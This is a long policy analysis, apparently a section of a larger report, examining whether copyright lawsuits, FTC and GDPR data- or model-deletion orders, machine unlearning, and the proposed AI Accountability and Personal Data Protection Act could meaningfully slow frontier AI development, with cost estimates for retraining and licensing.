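Critics complain that copyright suits stop small firms and leave large ones with fewer rivals, and Ross is an obvious example. Legal technology companies supported Ross in the appeals court and warned that the case would affect whether new research tools could compete, according to Frank (2025) of Free Law Project, one of the group. Ross had left the market long before a court decided that it had done anything wrong, so the expense of defending itself did more damage than the ruling.

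Fixed damages also depend little on a defendant's size. The ordinary minimum for the works in *Bartz*, $362 million, would bankrupt almost any start-up, but it equaled only nine or ten days of Anthropic's revenue at the rate reported in February 2026.

Ross made a search tool that did not generate text, so its closure left every frontier developer with the same rivals as before. A campaigner for slower AI might still welcome suits that close small companies, because governments can supervise a few large companies more easily than hundreds of small ones, and the large ones may race less if nobody can catch up. That argument holds only if the suits remove companies that were actually racing.

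Copyright owners could in principle sue a future frontier developer while it is still small. Anthropic was months old when it began downloading pirated books in 2021, and in May of that year it raised $124 million, about a third of the later $362 million minimum. A suit at that point might have destroyed the company, but no author knew about the downloads. By the time three authors sued in August 2024, Anthropic had Amazon and Google as investors, and a year later it could afford to settle.

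Developers rarely disclose what they train on, so this is likely to happen again. A start-up that copies in secret is least likely to be sued early on, when a suit could most easily bankrupt it. By the time a copyright owner has the evidence to sue, the company has either failed for other reasons or grown rich enough to pay. Secrecy did not protect Ross, because it was openly taking customers from the company whose text it had copied.

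Thomson Reuters, the established firm that gained from Ross's defeat, owned the text. It can continue to train its own tools on the headnotes and refuse to license them to competitors. Established developers of general-purpose AI could gain in a similar way if courts required licences, since Google and Meta have enormous amounts of their users' writing and the established firms have the money to buy more. The complaint about entrenchment therefore seems right as far as competition goes. It also shows that the firms stopped by suits are mostly the wrong ones for slowing AI, but it does not show that suits would backfire for that purpose.

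### Being paid and stopping development

Copyright owners who sue usually have goals other than slowing AI development. In *Bartz*, owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the listed works by April 2026. Only 350 valid opt-out requests arrived on time, covering 1,802 works, or less than 0.4% of the list. Most owners may have thought that $3,000 was more than they would otherwise get, and a few objectors wanted the models deleted or the training stopped. But a campaign that relies on copyright owners should expect nearly all of them to accept a reasonable offer.

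News publishers have behaved similarly. News Corp and Dotdash Meredith sold licences to OpenAI instead of suing it. In May 2025 the *Times* licensed its articles to Amazon for uses that included training AI models, while its suit against OpenAI continued. These publishers do not object to language models as such. A publisher that has sold a licence also has a reason to want the developer to prosper and renew the licence.

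One could answer that high enough costs would slow developers just as a ban would. A donor who wanted to impose such costs would struggle to find a more efficient way than lawsuits. The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Bartz* valued their past and expected work at $27.1 million and had spent about $3 million on other costs, so roughly $30 million in work and expenses cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

Expense delays a developer only if it cannot raise the money, though, and Anthropic raised twenty times the settlement in a single funding round five months after the figure became public. Anthropic was also paying mostly for having pirated the books. A developer that buys its books avoids that expense, and the next group of authors may find nothing comparable to sue over. The suits do not show how much licence fees would slow developers if every rights holder had to consent first, because no American court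 has created such a rule.

A judge can also order an infringer to stop, which is the remedy a campaign to slow AI would most want. But since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a copyright owner who wins a case must still show, among other things, that money would be inadequate and that an order would serve the public interest. An owner who has sold licences to other AI companies will find it hard to argue that money is inadequate.

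Licence deals help copyright owners prove that training harms their market, but they also suggest that the proper remedy is a fee rather than an injunction. An owner who has never sold a licence and would refuse any offer is the most likely to get an injunction. But such an owner has less commercial harm to show, and so may lose on fair use before the court considers an injunction.

A campaign could try to find or fund such a claimant, as the poster who wanted to pay for a suit over DALL-E 2 intended. It would need to choose someone with registered works, good evidence of copying and a firm dislike of AI, and hope that they would still refuse the developer's offer of several million dollars. A class action would be unsuitable because the lawyers and the judge must consider the interests of all the members, most of whom would take the money.

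Even that claimant could normally get an order only for the works in the suit. The developer would remove them from its next training set and continue with the rest. To stop the use of an existing model, a court would have to order its destruction, which the *Times* requested in its original complaint.

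## Orders to delete data or models

In thehalliard's 2022 proposal, developers would lose time mainly because they would have to keep finding and removing the data of people who had refused consent. The delay would depend on whether the law required them to remove it only from datasets or also from trained models. Deleting a record from a dataset is quick, but the only certain way to remove its influence from a trained model is to retrain the model, which would occupy a frontier developer's chips for weeks. An authority can also order a company to destroy the model. American regulators have done this several times, but there seems to be no public order to destroy a large language model, and European regulators treat the cost of retraining as a reason not to demand it.

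### Deleting a record from the dataset

The GDPR gives people rights over training data and, unless the model is anonymous, over the model itself. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, explains how developers should handle both. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) treats deletion from a training dataset much like deletion from any other large database.

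The hard part of deleting a person's data is finding it in the training text. A developer does not have to identify the people in that text just so that they can exercise their rights, and it may reply that it cannot find someone. The person can then help by supplying a username or the web addresses of the pages concerned. The CNIL suggests, but does not require, that developers keep an index of the addresses they scraped, as Common Crawl does.

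This moves most of the searching onto the person who objects. Searching an archive for everything by or about each person who refused would be expensive, but on the CNIL's reading the developer only has to look up a few addresses. A developer that has shared the dataset must also tell the recipients what it erased, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

### Why a model has no record to delete

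During pretraining, software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, with each adjustment building on the previous ones. The effect of any one page is therefore spread across billions of parameters that the model also uses for everything else. The CNIL calls each item's contribution "diffuse" and notes that researchers are still working on ways to trace it. Even if a model can recite someone's address, an engineer can't find and delete a line in its file that contains the address.

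Some chatbots also look things up in an attached database or on the web. The operator can delete a document from the attached database as it would from any other database. When someone complains about a chatbot's answer, the problem may be in that database rather than in the model.

Exact unlearning means producing the model that would have existed without the data. The simplest method is to remove the data and retrain from scratch. If the data first appeared late in training, the developer can restart from a copy of the model saved before that point. A method called SISA reduces the work by dividing the dataset into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only one of the models. But each model learns from only a fraction of the text, which is a serious drawback for language models because they get much of their ability from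 the size of their training set.

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and changes it a little. A common version continues training for a short time to reduce this quantity:

loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

A higher loss means worse predictions, so the second term trains the model to predict the unwanted material less well. The first term preserves its other abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two. This process takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training. The developer then has to show that the material is gone from the model, not just that the model has stopped repeating it in ordinary use.

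### Whether unlearned material comes back

Knowledge that a model has supposedly forgotten can return through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Suppose the stored values are 0.1 apart. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.31 to 0.33, both round to 0.3, and the change disappears. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so rounding can undo much of their effect. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after rounding to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values, more than 99.9% of parameters matched those of the original model. In some cases, 80% or more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge returned.

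Other recovery methods don't alter the model. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes two of these alongside quantization. One samples from the model's possible answers instead of always taking the most likely word. The other repeats the key words in a question, in case unlearning has only reduced the model's attention to them. The benchmark measures how much of the lost knowledge each method restores. For example, if unlearning cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 20% and an attack raised it to 68%, the attack would have restored four fifths of the loss.

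Newer unlearning methods withstand rounding better. *KUDA* (2026) found that rounding its unlearned models to 8 or 4 bits did not consistently restore what they had forgotten, although 4-bit rounding made them somewhat worse at other tasks. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also describes its method as robust, but its results are mixed. It used a standard test that measures how well a model meant to forget a set of news articles or books can still reproduce the text or answer questions about it.

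| Score after unlearning (lower is better) | Full precision | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| News: reproducing the text | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| News: answering questions | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Books: reproducing the text | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Books: answering questions | 30.90 | 25.48 |

The model recovered some of the news it had unlearned, but not the books. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (September 2026) still describes many unlearning methods as vulnerable to quantization.

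A different experiment suggests that a model can sometimes work out what it has unlearned. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms and then set them problems that needed those algorithms. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 20 without hints. All 11 were among the 12 algorithms whose test problems were fairly easy, and the models recovered none of the six with the hardest problems. Some of the recoveries may have come from traces that unlearning left behind, since the paper does not claim complete removal. A model that had unlearned a person's phone number could recover it only from such traces, because nobody can deduce a phone number from general principles.

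A regulator who read these results could reasonably refuse to accept approximate unlearning as deletion. That would leave retraining, the strict remedy and the one that could delay developers. If unlearning becomes reliable, developers will be able to comply properly in hours or days, and the case for using deletion orders to slow them down will be even weaker.

### The models that American companies had to destroy

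The best-known destruction orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever that about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company took millions of faces from users' photos between September 2017 and August 2019 and combined them with public images in four datasets to develop face recognition. It tested and discarded the technology from the first two datasets, and sent the technology from the third to a government laboratory to be compared with competitors' technology. It used the technology from the fourth in the app and in a product it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

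Everalbum limited the fourth dataset to users who had turned on face recognition. But the pop-up message had asked them only whether they wanted albums of themselves and their friends, so they had not agreed to let Everalbum use their data to train a commercial product.

Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, announced in January 2021, Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without consent, along with every model or algorithm "developed in whole or in part" from users' biometric data. If a regulator applied that wording to scraped text, a developer would have to delete a whole model because of one unlawfully used web page.

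The order does not seem to have delayed Everalbum much. The company, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC in its compliance report that it had deleted everything on schedule. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the settlement, and the technology it sold no longer relied on Ever's photos. Paravision instead trained its technology on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and Europe who had promised to obtain consent. It still described its technology as among the highest-ranked in the world.

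WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, collected children's data through Kurbo, a weight-management app, without proper parental consent. FTC chair Lina Khan said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the company had marketed its services for children as young as eight. In March 2022 a court approved a settlement that required the company to destroy the data unless parents later consented. The company also had 90 days to destroy any models built even partly on that data, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022).

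In 2023 the FTC reached a similar settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, comparing customers with a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them low quality. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, to tell its suppliers to do the same, and to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020.

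None of the three orders involved a large language model, and the cases concerned companies' treatment of their own users or customers. Someone who scrapes a public web page has usually made no promise to its author, so the FTC would need a different argument against scraping. A developer that secretly trained on its customers' private conversations would be much closer to Everalbum's position.

The FTC has since become less interested in the remedy. Its 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai, required no deletion, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Commissioner Mark Meador said that all remedies remained available but had to solve the problem at hand. In December 2025 the agency had also withdrawn an order against the AI company Rytr, partly because it considered the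 order an undue burden on AI innovation, according to Krawiec's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

Clarifai deleted the three million photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them, and certified this to the FTC on 7 April 2026. It had received the photos in 2014 (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026). Deleting face-recognition models trained on twelve-year-old data was probably a small loss for the company.

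Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order a correction to past settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep algorithms improved with illegally obtained data, according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous*.

### The European power to erase a model

European regulators can also order a company to erase a model. According to a December 2024 opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), when a company has unlawfully trained a model on personal data, a regulator may fine it, temporarily restrict the use of the data, or order the company to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate.

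To decide whether a measure is proportionate, a regulator may consider the risk to the people concerned, how serious the violation is, how much personal data is involved, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the company could remedy the violation in another way, such as by retraining the model. A large developer can therefore offer to retrain the model instead of destroying it, and can argue that even retraining would cost too much.

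When individuals ask a developer to erase their data from a model, the CNIL weighs the harm that disclosure might do to them against the computing power, staff and money needed to comply, and the environmental impact. Someone whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal has a strong claim. But one person's claim will rarely outweigh the expense of retraining a large language model, and the bigger the model, the stronger the developer's objection. This expense therefore helps developers avoid the duty altogether, which limits how much erasure requests can slow them.

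No European regulator appears to have used the EDPB's strongest remedy on a large language model. Italy's regulator stopped at a temporary ban and a fine, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission prefers to intervene before a product reaches the market. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 as a voluntary process that lets the regulator influence a product's design before the company starts using the data. A regulator that has advised on a product's design will probably find it awkward to order the resulting model deleted.

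### What a retraining order would cost

A worked example shows how much time a strict order could take. Suppose a model needed 10^26 operations, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Kaplan's account. The developer has 100,000 chips, each of which delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Pretraining the model again then takes:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

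That is about 29 days, or 69 million chip-hours. The run costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price the Olmo team used, and $278 million at $4. The lower figure is less than a tenth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, which required the company to destroy pirated files but not any models.

The developer then has to repeat the later stages, including reinforcement learning, and test the result. The larger Olmo 3 model went through pretraining and two short follow-on stages, and everything after that took nine days, but frontier developers now use much more computing for reinforcement learning. The table assumes that the later stages need as much computing as pretraining and that testing takes a month.

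| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 69 million | $139 million | 29 days |
| Later training | 69 million | $139 million | 29 days |
| Testing | Few | Small | 30 days |
| Total | 139 million | $278 million | 88 days |

Customers would wait nearly three months for the replacement, but the developer could resume work on its next model after 58 days, because testing leaves most of the chips free. If it could rent another 100,000 chips, it might hardly have to interrupt that work, though few suppliers could provide so many connected chips at short notice.

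Lost sales could cost a developer far more than computing. If its model brought in all of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026, withdrawing it for 88 days until a replacement was ready would cost about $3.4 billion. A developer with several models would lose less, unless it had trained all of them on the forbidden data. Such an order might interrupt a developer's growth, but the regulator would have to accept cutting off millions of customers, most of whom had no part in the violation.

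An order to delete a model costs the developer less the longer the regulator takes to issue it. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer can match a year-old model with a sixth of the computing, so pretraining would take about five days and cost $23 million. In practice the developer would offer its newer model instead of retraining, if it could show that the newer model did not contain the data.

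A deletion order adds almost no expense or delay if the developer may wait until its next scheduled model to leave the data out. The developer adds some addresses to a blocklist and trains as planned, with no extra run and no lost time apart from any effect of having less text. By the earlier calculation, losing even the 8% of text covered by today's opt-outs would delay it by only about four days, and a few thousand people's data is far less than that. The CNIL lets developers retrain periodically and deal with many requests at once, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. The developer must then give users the updated version, and may require them by contract to keep up to date. Such a contract would be hard to enforce for a model that anyone can download, because old copies would remain on other people's computers.

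The deadline therefore matters more than the duty to erase. The GDPR generally requires a response within a month. If that response had to include a model retrained without the person's data, the developer in the example would miss the deadline, because training alone takes 58 days. Even if it had to repeat only pretraining, one run a month would keep all its chips busy almost all the time and cost about $1.7 billion a year. The richest developers could pay for a second set of chips. A developer with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for each run and could never comply. Such a law would cause long delays, but mostly at companies well behind the frontier, and no regulator interprets the GDPR that way.

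### Output filters

Regulators have accepted output filters, which are much cheaper than retraining. A filter checks what the model has written before the user sees it, and blocks or changes anything that breaks a rule. Developers can add one without changing the model's parameters. PPC Land reports that the CNIL expects robust filters or similar measures where retraining would be disproportionate. The CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of names, which would itself be a list of people who wanted privacy.

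The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can help a developer justify using personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commission counted them among the improvements Meta had made before it trained on Europeans' posts. A filter also directly addresses the complaint that the CNIL takes most seriously, a harmful falsehood about an identifiable person, because the harm comes from the chatbot's answer rather than its parameters.

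Filters are imperfect, as the CNIL admits. The material remains in the model, and an unusual question might get it past the filter. A filter also offers no protection if users can download the model and run it without one.

Some legal scholars and computer scientists argue that no repair to a model after training should be enough. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the assumption that a model complies with the law once its answers match those of a model that never saw the data. They argue that even if unlearning worked perfectly, the developer would already have copied the text without permission, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft. They add that the model's parameters can count as a copy if someone can extract the text from them by any technical means, and that court orders may have to cover the model itself to take away the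 developer's gain.

That argument assumes that training without permission is infringement, which Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected on the facts before them. Even where the assumption holds, it makes the developer liable but doesn't determine the remedy. Utsunomiya and colleagues accept that returning stolen goods can reduce a thief's sentence, and a court could likewise award money and let the developer keep a filtered model. A deletion order would delay AI development only if a judge or regulator rejected filters, unlearning and payment in the same case, while the model was still worth keeping.

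## A proposed American law requiring consent

A deletion order comes after a developer has trained its model, but Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want developers to get consent before training. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act is the closest real legislation to the law that thehalliard imagined in 2022. It is stricter than that law because it would exclude the data of everyone who had not agreed, not only of people who had refused. If courts enforced the bill as written, it could delay developers by many months.

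The bill has little chance of passing soon. The senators introduced it on 21 July 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the same day. Congress Docket's tracking page, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), listed no further action as of June 2026. Unless both chambers pass the bill first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

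### What the bill covers

The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would make it unlawful to use two kinds of data without consent. The first is any information that someone could reasonably link to a specific person, even indirectly, including IP addresses, browsing history and inferences about the person. The second is any work by an individual that copyright protects, whether or not they registered it. Prohibited uses would include training a generative AI system that the provider sells, licenses or otherwise uses, and generating content that imitates a person's data or substantially derives from it.

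Nearly every web page contains one kind or the other. The bill has no exception for public figures, public records, journalism or research, and it applies to everyone, not just AI companies. Read literally, it would require a developer to get Hawley's consent before training on a news report about the bill, and might require a newspaper to get his consent before printing one. Courts would probably narrow the wording to protect free speech, but developers would not know in advance by how much.

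A person must consent through a clear, affirmative act before the data is used, knowing the specific use. A company cannot get consent by deception, or by making it a condition of a service that doesn't need the data. If another company will receive the data, the person must see that company's name in a notice separate from the terms of service, and a link to a privacy policy is not enough.

These conditions would rule out the usual shortcuts. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, points out on the economics site ProMarket that Reddit's users give it the right to sublicense their posts for AI training when they accept its terms. Under the bill, Reddit would have to ask those users again, naming Google, before Google could train on their posts. A licence from a newspaper might not be enough either, because consent has to come from the individual, which could mean the reporter and everyone named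 in the article. Open licences don't name the companies that will train on the work, so a developer could not safely rely on an openly licensed collection like the Common Pile.

### Who could sue, and for how much

Anyone whose data a company had used without consent could sue the company, and anyone who had helped it, in federal or state court. The company would have to prove that it had consent, so a missing record would count against it. A successful claimant would receive their actual loss, three times the profit the company made from their data, or $1,000, whichever was largest. The court could also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order the defendant to stop.

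The $1,000 minimum would usually apply. If a developer made $10 billion in profit from a model trained on the data of 315 million people, each person's share would be about $32, or $95 when trebled. Even so, a class action for one million people would be worth at least $1 billion, and one for 100 million people at least $100 billion, more than the $72.4 billion maximum that Anthropic faced over pirated books. Unlike fixed damages for copyright infringement, the minimum would not depend on registration.

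The bill's rules on arbitration would make class actions possible. Many online services require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to sue as a group. The bill would void both requirements for claims brought under it if the customer had agreed to them before the dispute arose. A judge would still have to decide whether millions of people's claims were similar enough to hear together. The judge might also object to ruinous damages, as the court in the Anthropic case warned that appeals judges could.

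### Clearing a training set

The Olmo 3 training mix shows how much work compliance would take. It had 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from 3.15 billion web documents averaging about 1,070 words. For each document, the developer would have to find the owner and anyone else the text describes, ask them all for consent, and keep proof of their answers.

At a kilobyte each, 3.15 billion records would fit on a single disk. Checking that they were true would be much harder. A blog may identify its author only by a nickname, and the person who posted a text may have copied it from someone else. One work can also have many owners. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music track, which may belong to several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and another musician whose recording it samples. A forum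 thread could have dozens of authors. If the average document described two people besides its owner, the developer would need up to 6.3 billion further permissions, though fewer in practice because some people appear on many pages.

The bill does not mention withdrawing consent. Someone who changed their mind could presumably keep their data out of future models but not existing ones. Hutiri and colleagues note that the problem gets worse when developers train later models on text written by earlier ones, because nobody can trace the original owners. The bill partly addresses this by covering data derived from personal information, which would probably include synthetic text about a real person. It has no matching clause for text derived from copyrighted works, although a close imitation might still count as a use.

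Since consent must be to a "specific" use, a court might also decide that permission to train one model does not cover the next. Developers would then have to ask again for every generation of models, which could cause a delay each time. They would no doubt write consent forms that covered all their future models, and courts would have to decide whether those forms were specific enough.

### The price of the text and the price of asking

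Nobody knows what web authors would charge, but existing deals give a range. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that the image library Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures for some $6 million, or 2 to 4 cents each, and that the publisher HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft for $5,000 a title, half of which went to the author. For a 100,000-word book, $5,000 is 5 cents a word. Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of writing training text again using a wage that comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or 0.2 cents a word.

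The table applies these prices to Olmo 3's web documents and compares the totals with $139 million, the computing cost of the large pretraining run in the earlier retraining example. *The Token Tax* (2025) gives a similar estimate, $105 million, for training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

| Basis for the price | Per document | All 3.15 billion documents | Compared with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freepik's pictures | $0.03 | $95 million | About two thirds |
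| Low-wage writing | $2.28 | $7.2 billion | 52 times |
| HarperCollins's books | $53 | $168 billion | 1,200 times |

The bottom row is unrealistically high, because Microsoft chose those books and no developer would pay as much for an average web page. The top row may be too low, since Freepik could sell its whole library in one contract. The computing figure leaves out failed experiments, later training and the chips that serve customers, so licences would be a smaller share of a developer's whole budget than the table suggests. But many licences last only a few years, so a developer would have to renew them.

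At the lowest price, asking owners for consent would cost much more than licensing their text. Suppose each owner had written ten of the documents, which makes 315 million owners. Suppose also that finding an owner, checking their identity, recording their answer and paying them took ten minutes of work at $30 an hour. Asking each owner would then cost $5, and each would receive 30 cents. Asking all of them would cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 17 times the price of the licences. At the low-wage price, each owner would receive about $23, which is more than the $5 cost of asking.

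At ten minutes for each of 315 million owners, the work would also take 52.5 million hours, or a year for about 26,000 people. Developers seem to care more about the time than the price. *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible* (Stratton, 2025) quotes a *New York Times* report that managers, lawyers and engineers at Meta discussed gathering copyrighted text without permission because negotiating licences "would take too long". They were thinking of publishers, artists, musicians and news companies, which are far easier to find than people who post on forums.

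Software could do much of the work of seeking consent. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) examine markets in which AI agents handle copyright licences, and an agent could write to millions of people in a day. But the bill still requires a person to agree, and most people ignore messages from companies they have never dealt with. Scammers would presumably send similar messages offering 30 cents, making people less likely to answer the real ones.

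Developers would also leave out text whenever they were unsure they had consent. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of paying $1,000 has an expected cost of 10 cents, more than three times the lowest price of a document. This caution could remove more text than the refusals.

### Collective licensing

Collective licensing reduces the number of negotiations. An organisation signs up many owners, sells one licence covering all their works, and divides the money among them. If ten developers each had to approach 315 million owners, they would need 3.15 billion agreements, costing almost $16 billion at $5 each. With a single organisation, each owner would register once and each developer would sign one contract, so the total cost would fall to about $1.6 billion.

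That is still a lot of registrations. The cost would fall much further if the organisation could license the works of people who had never joined, unless they objected. Nordic countries allow this for some uses of copyrighted works. But it would turn the opt-in rule back into an opt-out rule. The bill does not allow this, because it requires every individual to agree and to see the names of the companies that will get their data.

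Sag doubts that even a large collective could pay most authors. ASCAP, which collects fees when American businesses and broadcasters play its members' music, has a minimum payment of $1 by direct deposit and $100 by cheque. It also has records of what people played, but nobody can reliably tell how much a particular web page contributed to a chatbot's answer, so an organisation for AI training would have to divide its income more or less equally. At the Freepik price, each of the 315 million owners would be due 30 cents, which is below both of ASCAP's minimums.

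Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, argues that the difficulty of licensing the whole web distracts from professional writing, which is easy to license. The association has about 110 members, and a single publisher may own more than 100,000 titles. Just fifteen news groups account for 10% to 13% of the web addresses in WebText, which OpenAI used for its early models, and in two public imitations of it. The WebText figure covers only its thousand largest sites. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences to businesses, extended its standard licence in 2024 to cover some internal uses of AI.

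Stratton is right about professional text, and Sag seems right about other text. According to Sag, the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3. A law that covered only books and newspapers would therefore mostly require developers to spend money and a few months negotiating with companies that want to sell. A law that also covered forum posts and personal blogs could deprive them of most of their text.

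A collective could also refuse to sell. Developers can ignore one author's refusal, but they might not be able to ignore millions at once. This was the appeal of the 2023 proposal for a data owners' cartel. But an organisation that represents authors exists to get them paid. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models the market mathematically. In the model, separate owners get too little for their work because an AI company with few rivals can set the price, and the most original authors lose the most. An intermediary that bargains for everyone corrects this if it has full information about what each author contributes, and the result is better pay and better AI. That is a good reason to want collective licensing, but not a way to slow AI down.

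### Drafting choices that decide the delay

The bill's most important feature is its default, which bars training on text unless the owner consents. If owners consented about as rarely as IdoSell's merchants did, a developer might keep only 4% of its text, and the delay under the earlier formula would be 8.6 months instead of a few days. The bill would also cover copies that developers already hold, because training on an old copy is a new use.

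The bill does not mention existing models. It gives no starting date, so it would take effect the day the president signed it. American courts presume that a new law does not punish past conduct, which would probably protect training that had already finished. It is less clear whether developers could still sell the resulting models, because the bill forbids anyone to "otherwise exploit" the data. If courts let developers keep using old models, the leading companies could improve them with reinforcement learning while they waited for consent, and could use them to write new training text. A company without an old model would have to start from almost nothing.

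If Congress gave companies a year or two to prepare, the law might even speed up training for a while, since each developer would have a reason to finish its largest run before the deadline. Forbidding the sale of existing models would prevent that, but it would take chatbots away from many millions of people, and Congress seems very unlikely to agree to it.

An injunction could cause more delay than damages because a developer cannot simply pay and carry on. When music publishers asked a court to restrain Anthropic before trial, Jared Kaplan told the judge that the resulting delay would hurt the company's "ability to innovate and iterate", according to Stratton. A defendant has reasons to exaggerate, and the claim went untested because the judge refused the injunction in March 2025. The bill allows injunctions for people who win their case, but it neither requires judges to grant them nor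 makes them easier to get before trial. An injunction won by a single claimant would probably cover only that claimant's data. A law written to cause delay would let a court halt a whole training run until the developer showed that it had consent for the data.

Exceptions could undo the law's effects. Congress might accept a licence from whoever owns the copyright, without requiring consent from the people who wrote the text or appear in it. Publishers would support that change, and developers could then license most professional writing through a few hundred contracts. Congress might also accept consent given through terms of service, which would let Google and Meta use their own users' posts by changing terms that few people read. Both exceptions sound reasonable, but they would help the richest developers most. Even without them, a company with billions of users could put a consent button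 in its app, while a start-up would have to find people one at a time.

The bill would hardly affect text that developers commission, because a company can get a writer's consent in the contract. Such text is already a major expense. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that the human data used after pretraining costs more than the additional computing for that stage. Scale AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. Developers would probably respond to a consent law by commissioning more text.

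### The case for the bill

The sponsors present the bill as a way to protect intellectual property and privacy, not to slow AI. Townhall reported that Hawley introduced it after accusing AI companies of "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". Blumenthal stressed privacy and argued, in a statement published by Hawley's office, that people need legal tools of their own so that they don't have to rely on government enforcement alone. That is a fair criticism of the present system, in which the Federal Trade Commission chooses its cases and has lost interest in deletion orders. Axios (2025) noted that Congress had turned to data and copyright when regulating AI itself seemed a distant goal.

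Many creators want the same rule. In October 2024 more than 30,000 people, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the musician Thom Yorke, signed a statement calling the unlicensed use of creative works for AI training an unjust threat to their livelihoods. Copyright normally requires permission first, so in their view the bill would only apply an old principle to a new kind of copying. The bill could also help creators who would otherwise spend years in court and perhaps lose on fair use. It doesn't list fair use as a defence, so a developer could in theory win a copyright case and still owe damages under the new law.

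The main objection is that the bill would forbid far more than the practices its sponsors complain about. A law against taking novels and private data does not need to cover a public report of a senator's speech. The bill would also burden people with no connection to frontier AI, including university researchers and anyone who publishes a directory. A narrower bill would be easier to defend and more likely to pass, but most ways of narrowing it would also make it less effective at slowing AI development.

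### The federal government's position

The executive branch has taken the developers' side. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by large technology companies, asked President Trump to intervene in copyright class actions to support fair use and oppose large classes and heavy fixed damages. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a 20-page statement in the combined cases against OpenAI, which include the *New York Times* suit. This was apparently the first time the federal government had intervened directly in a case about AI training, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

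The department argued that training is highly transformative and that courts should judge it separately from anything a chatbot later writes. It called Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution "deeply flawed", arguing that copyright protects an author's expression, not the author's market. It also warned that if training required paid licences, only the largest technology companies could afford them (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find AI*). The department took no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible.

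The government is divided, however. The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, accepted the market dilution theory in a May 2025 report. The Trump administration has tried to dismiss the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, and the Justice Department told the court that her view did not deserve deference. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, calls the filing a huge victory for OpenAI but notes that the judge, Sidney Stein, is free to ignore it. Stein does not have to follow the Copyright Office either. Sag has argued for a similar reading of fair use for more than a decade. Four weeks after the filing, the Third Circuit rejected fair use in the narrower Ross case.

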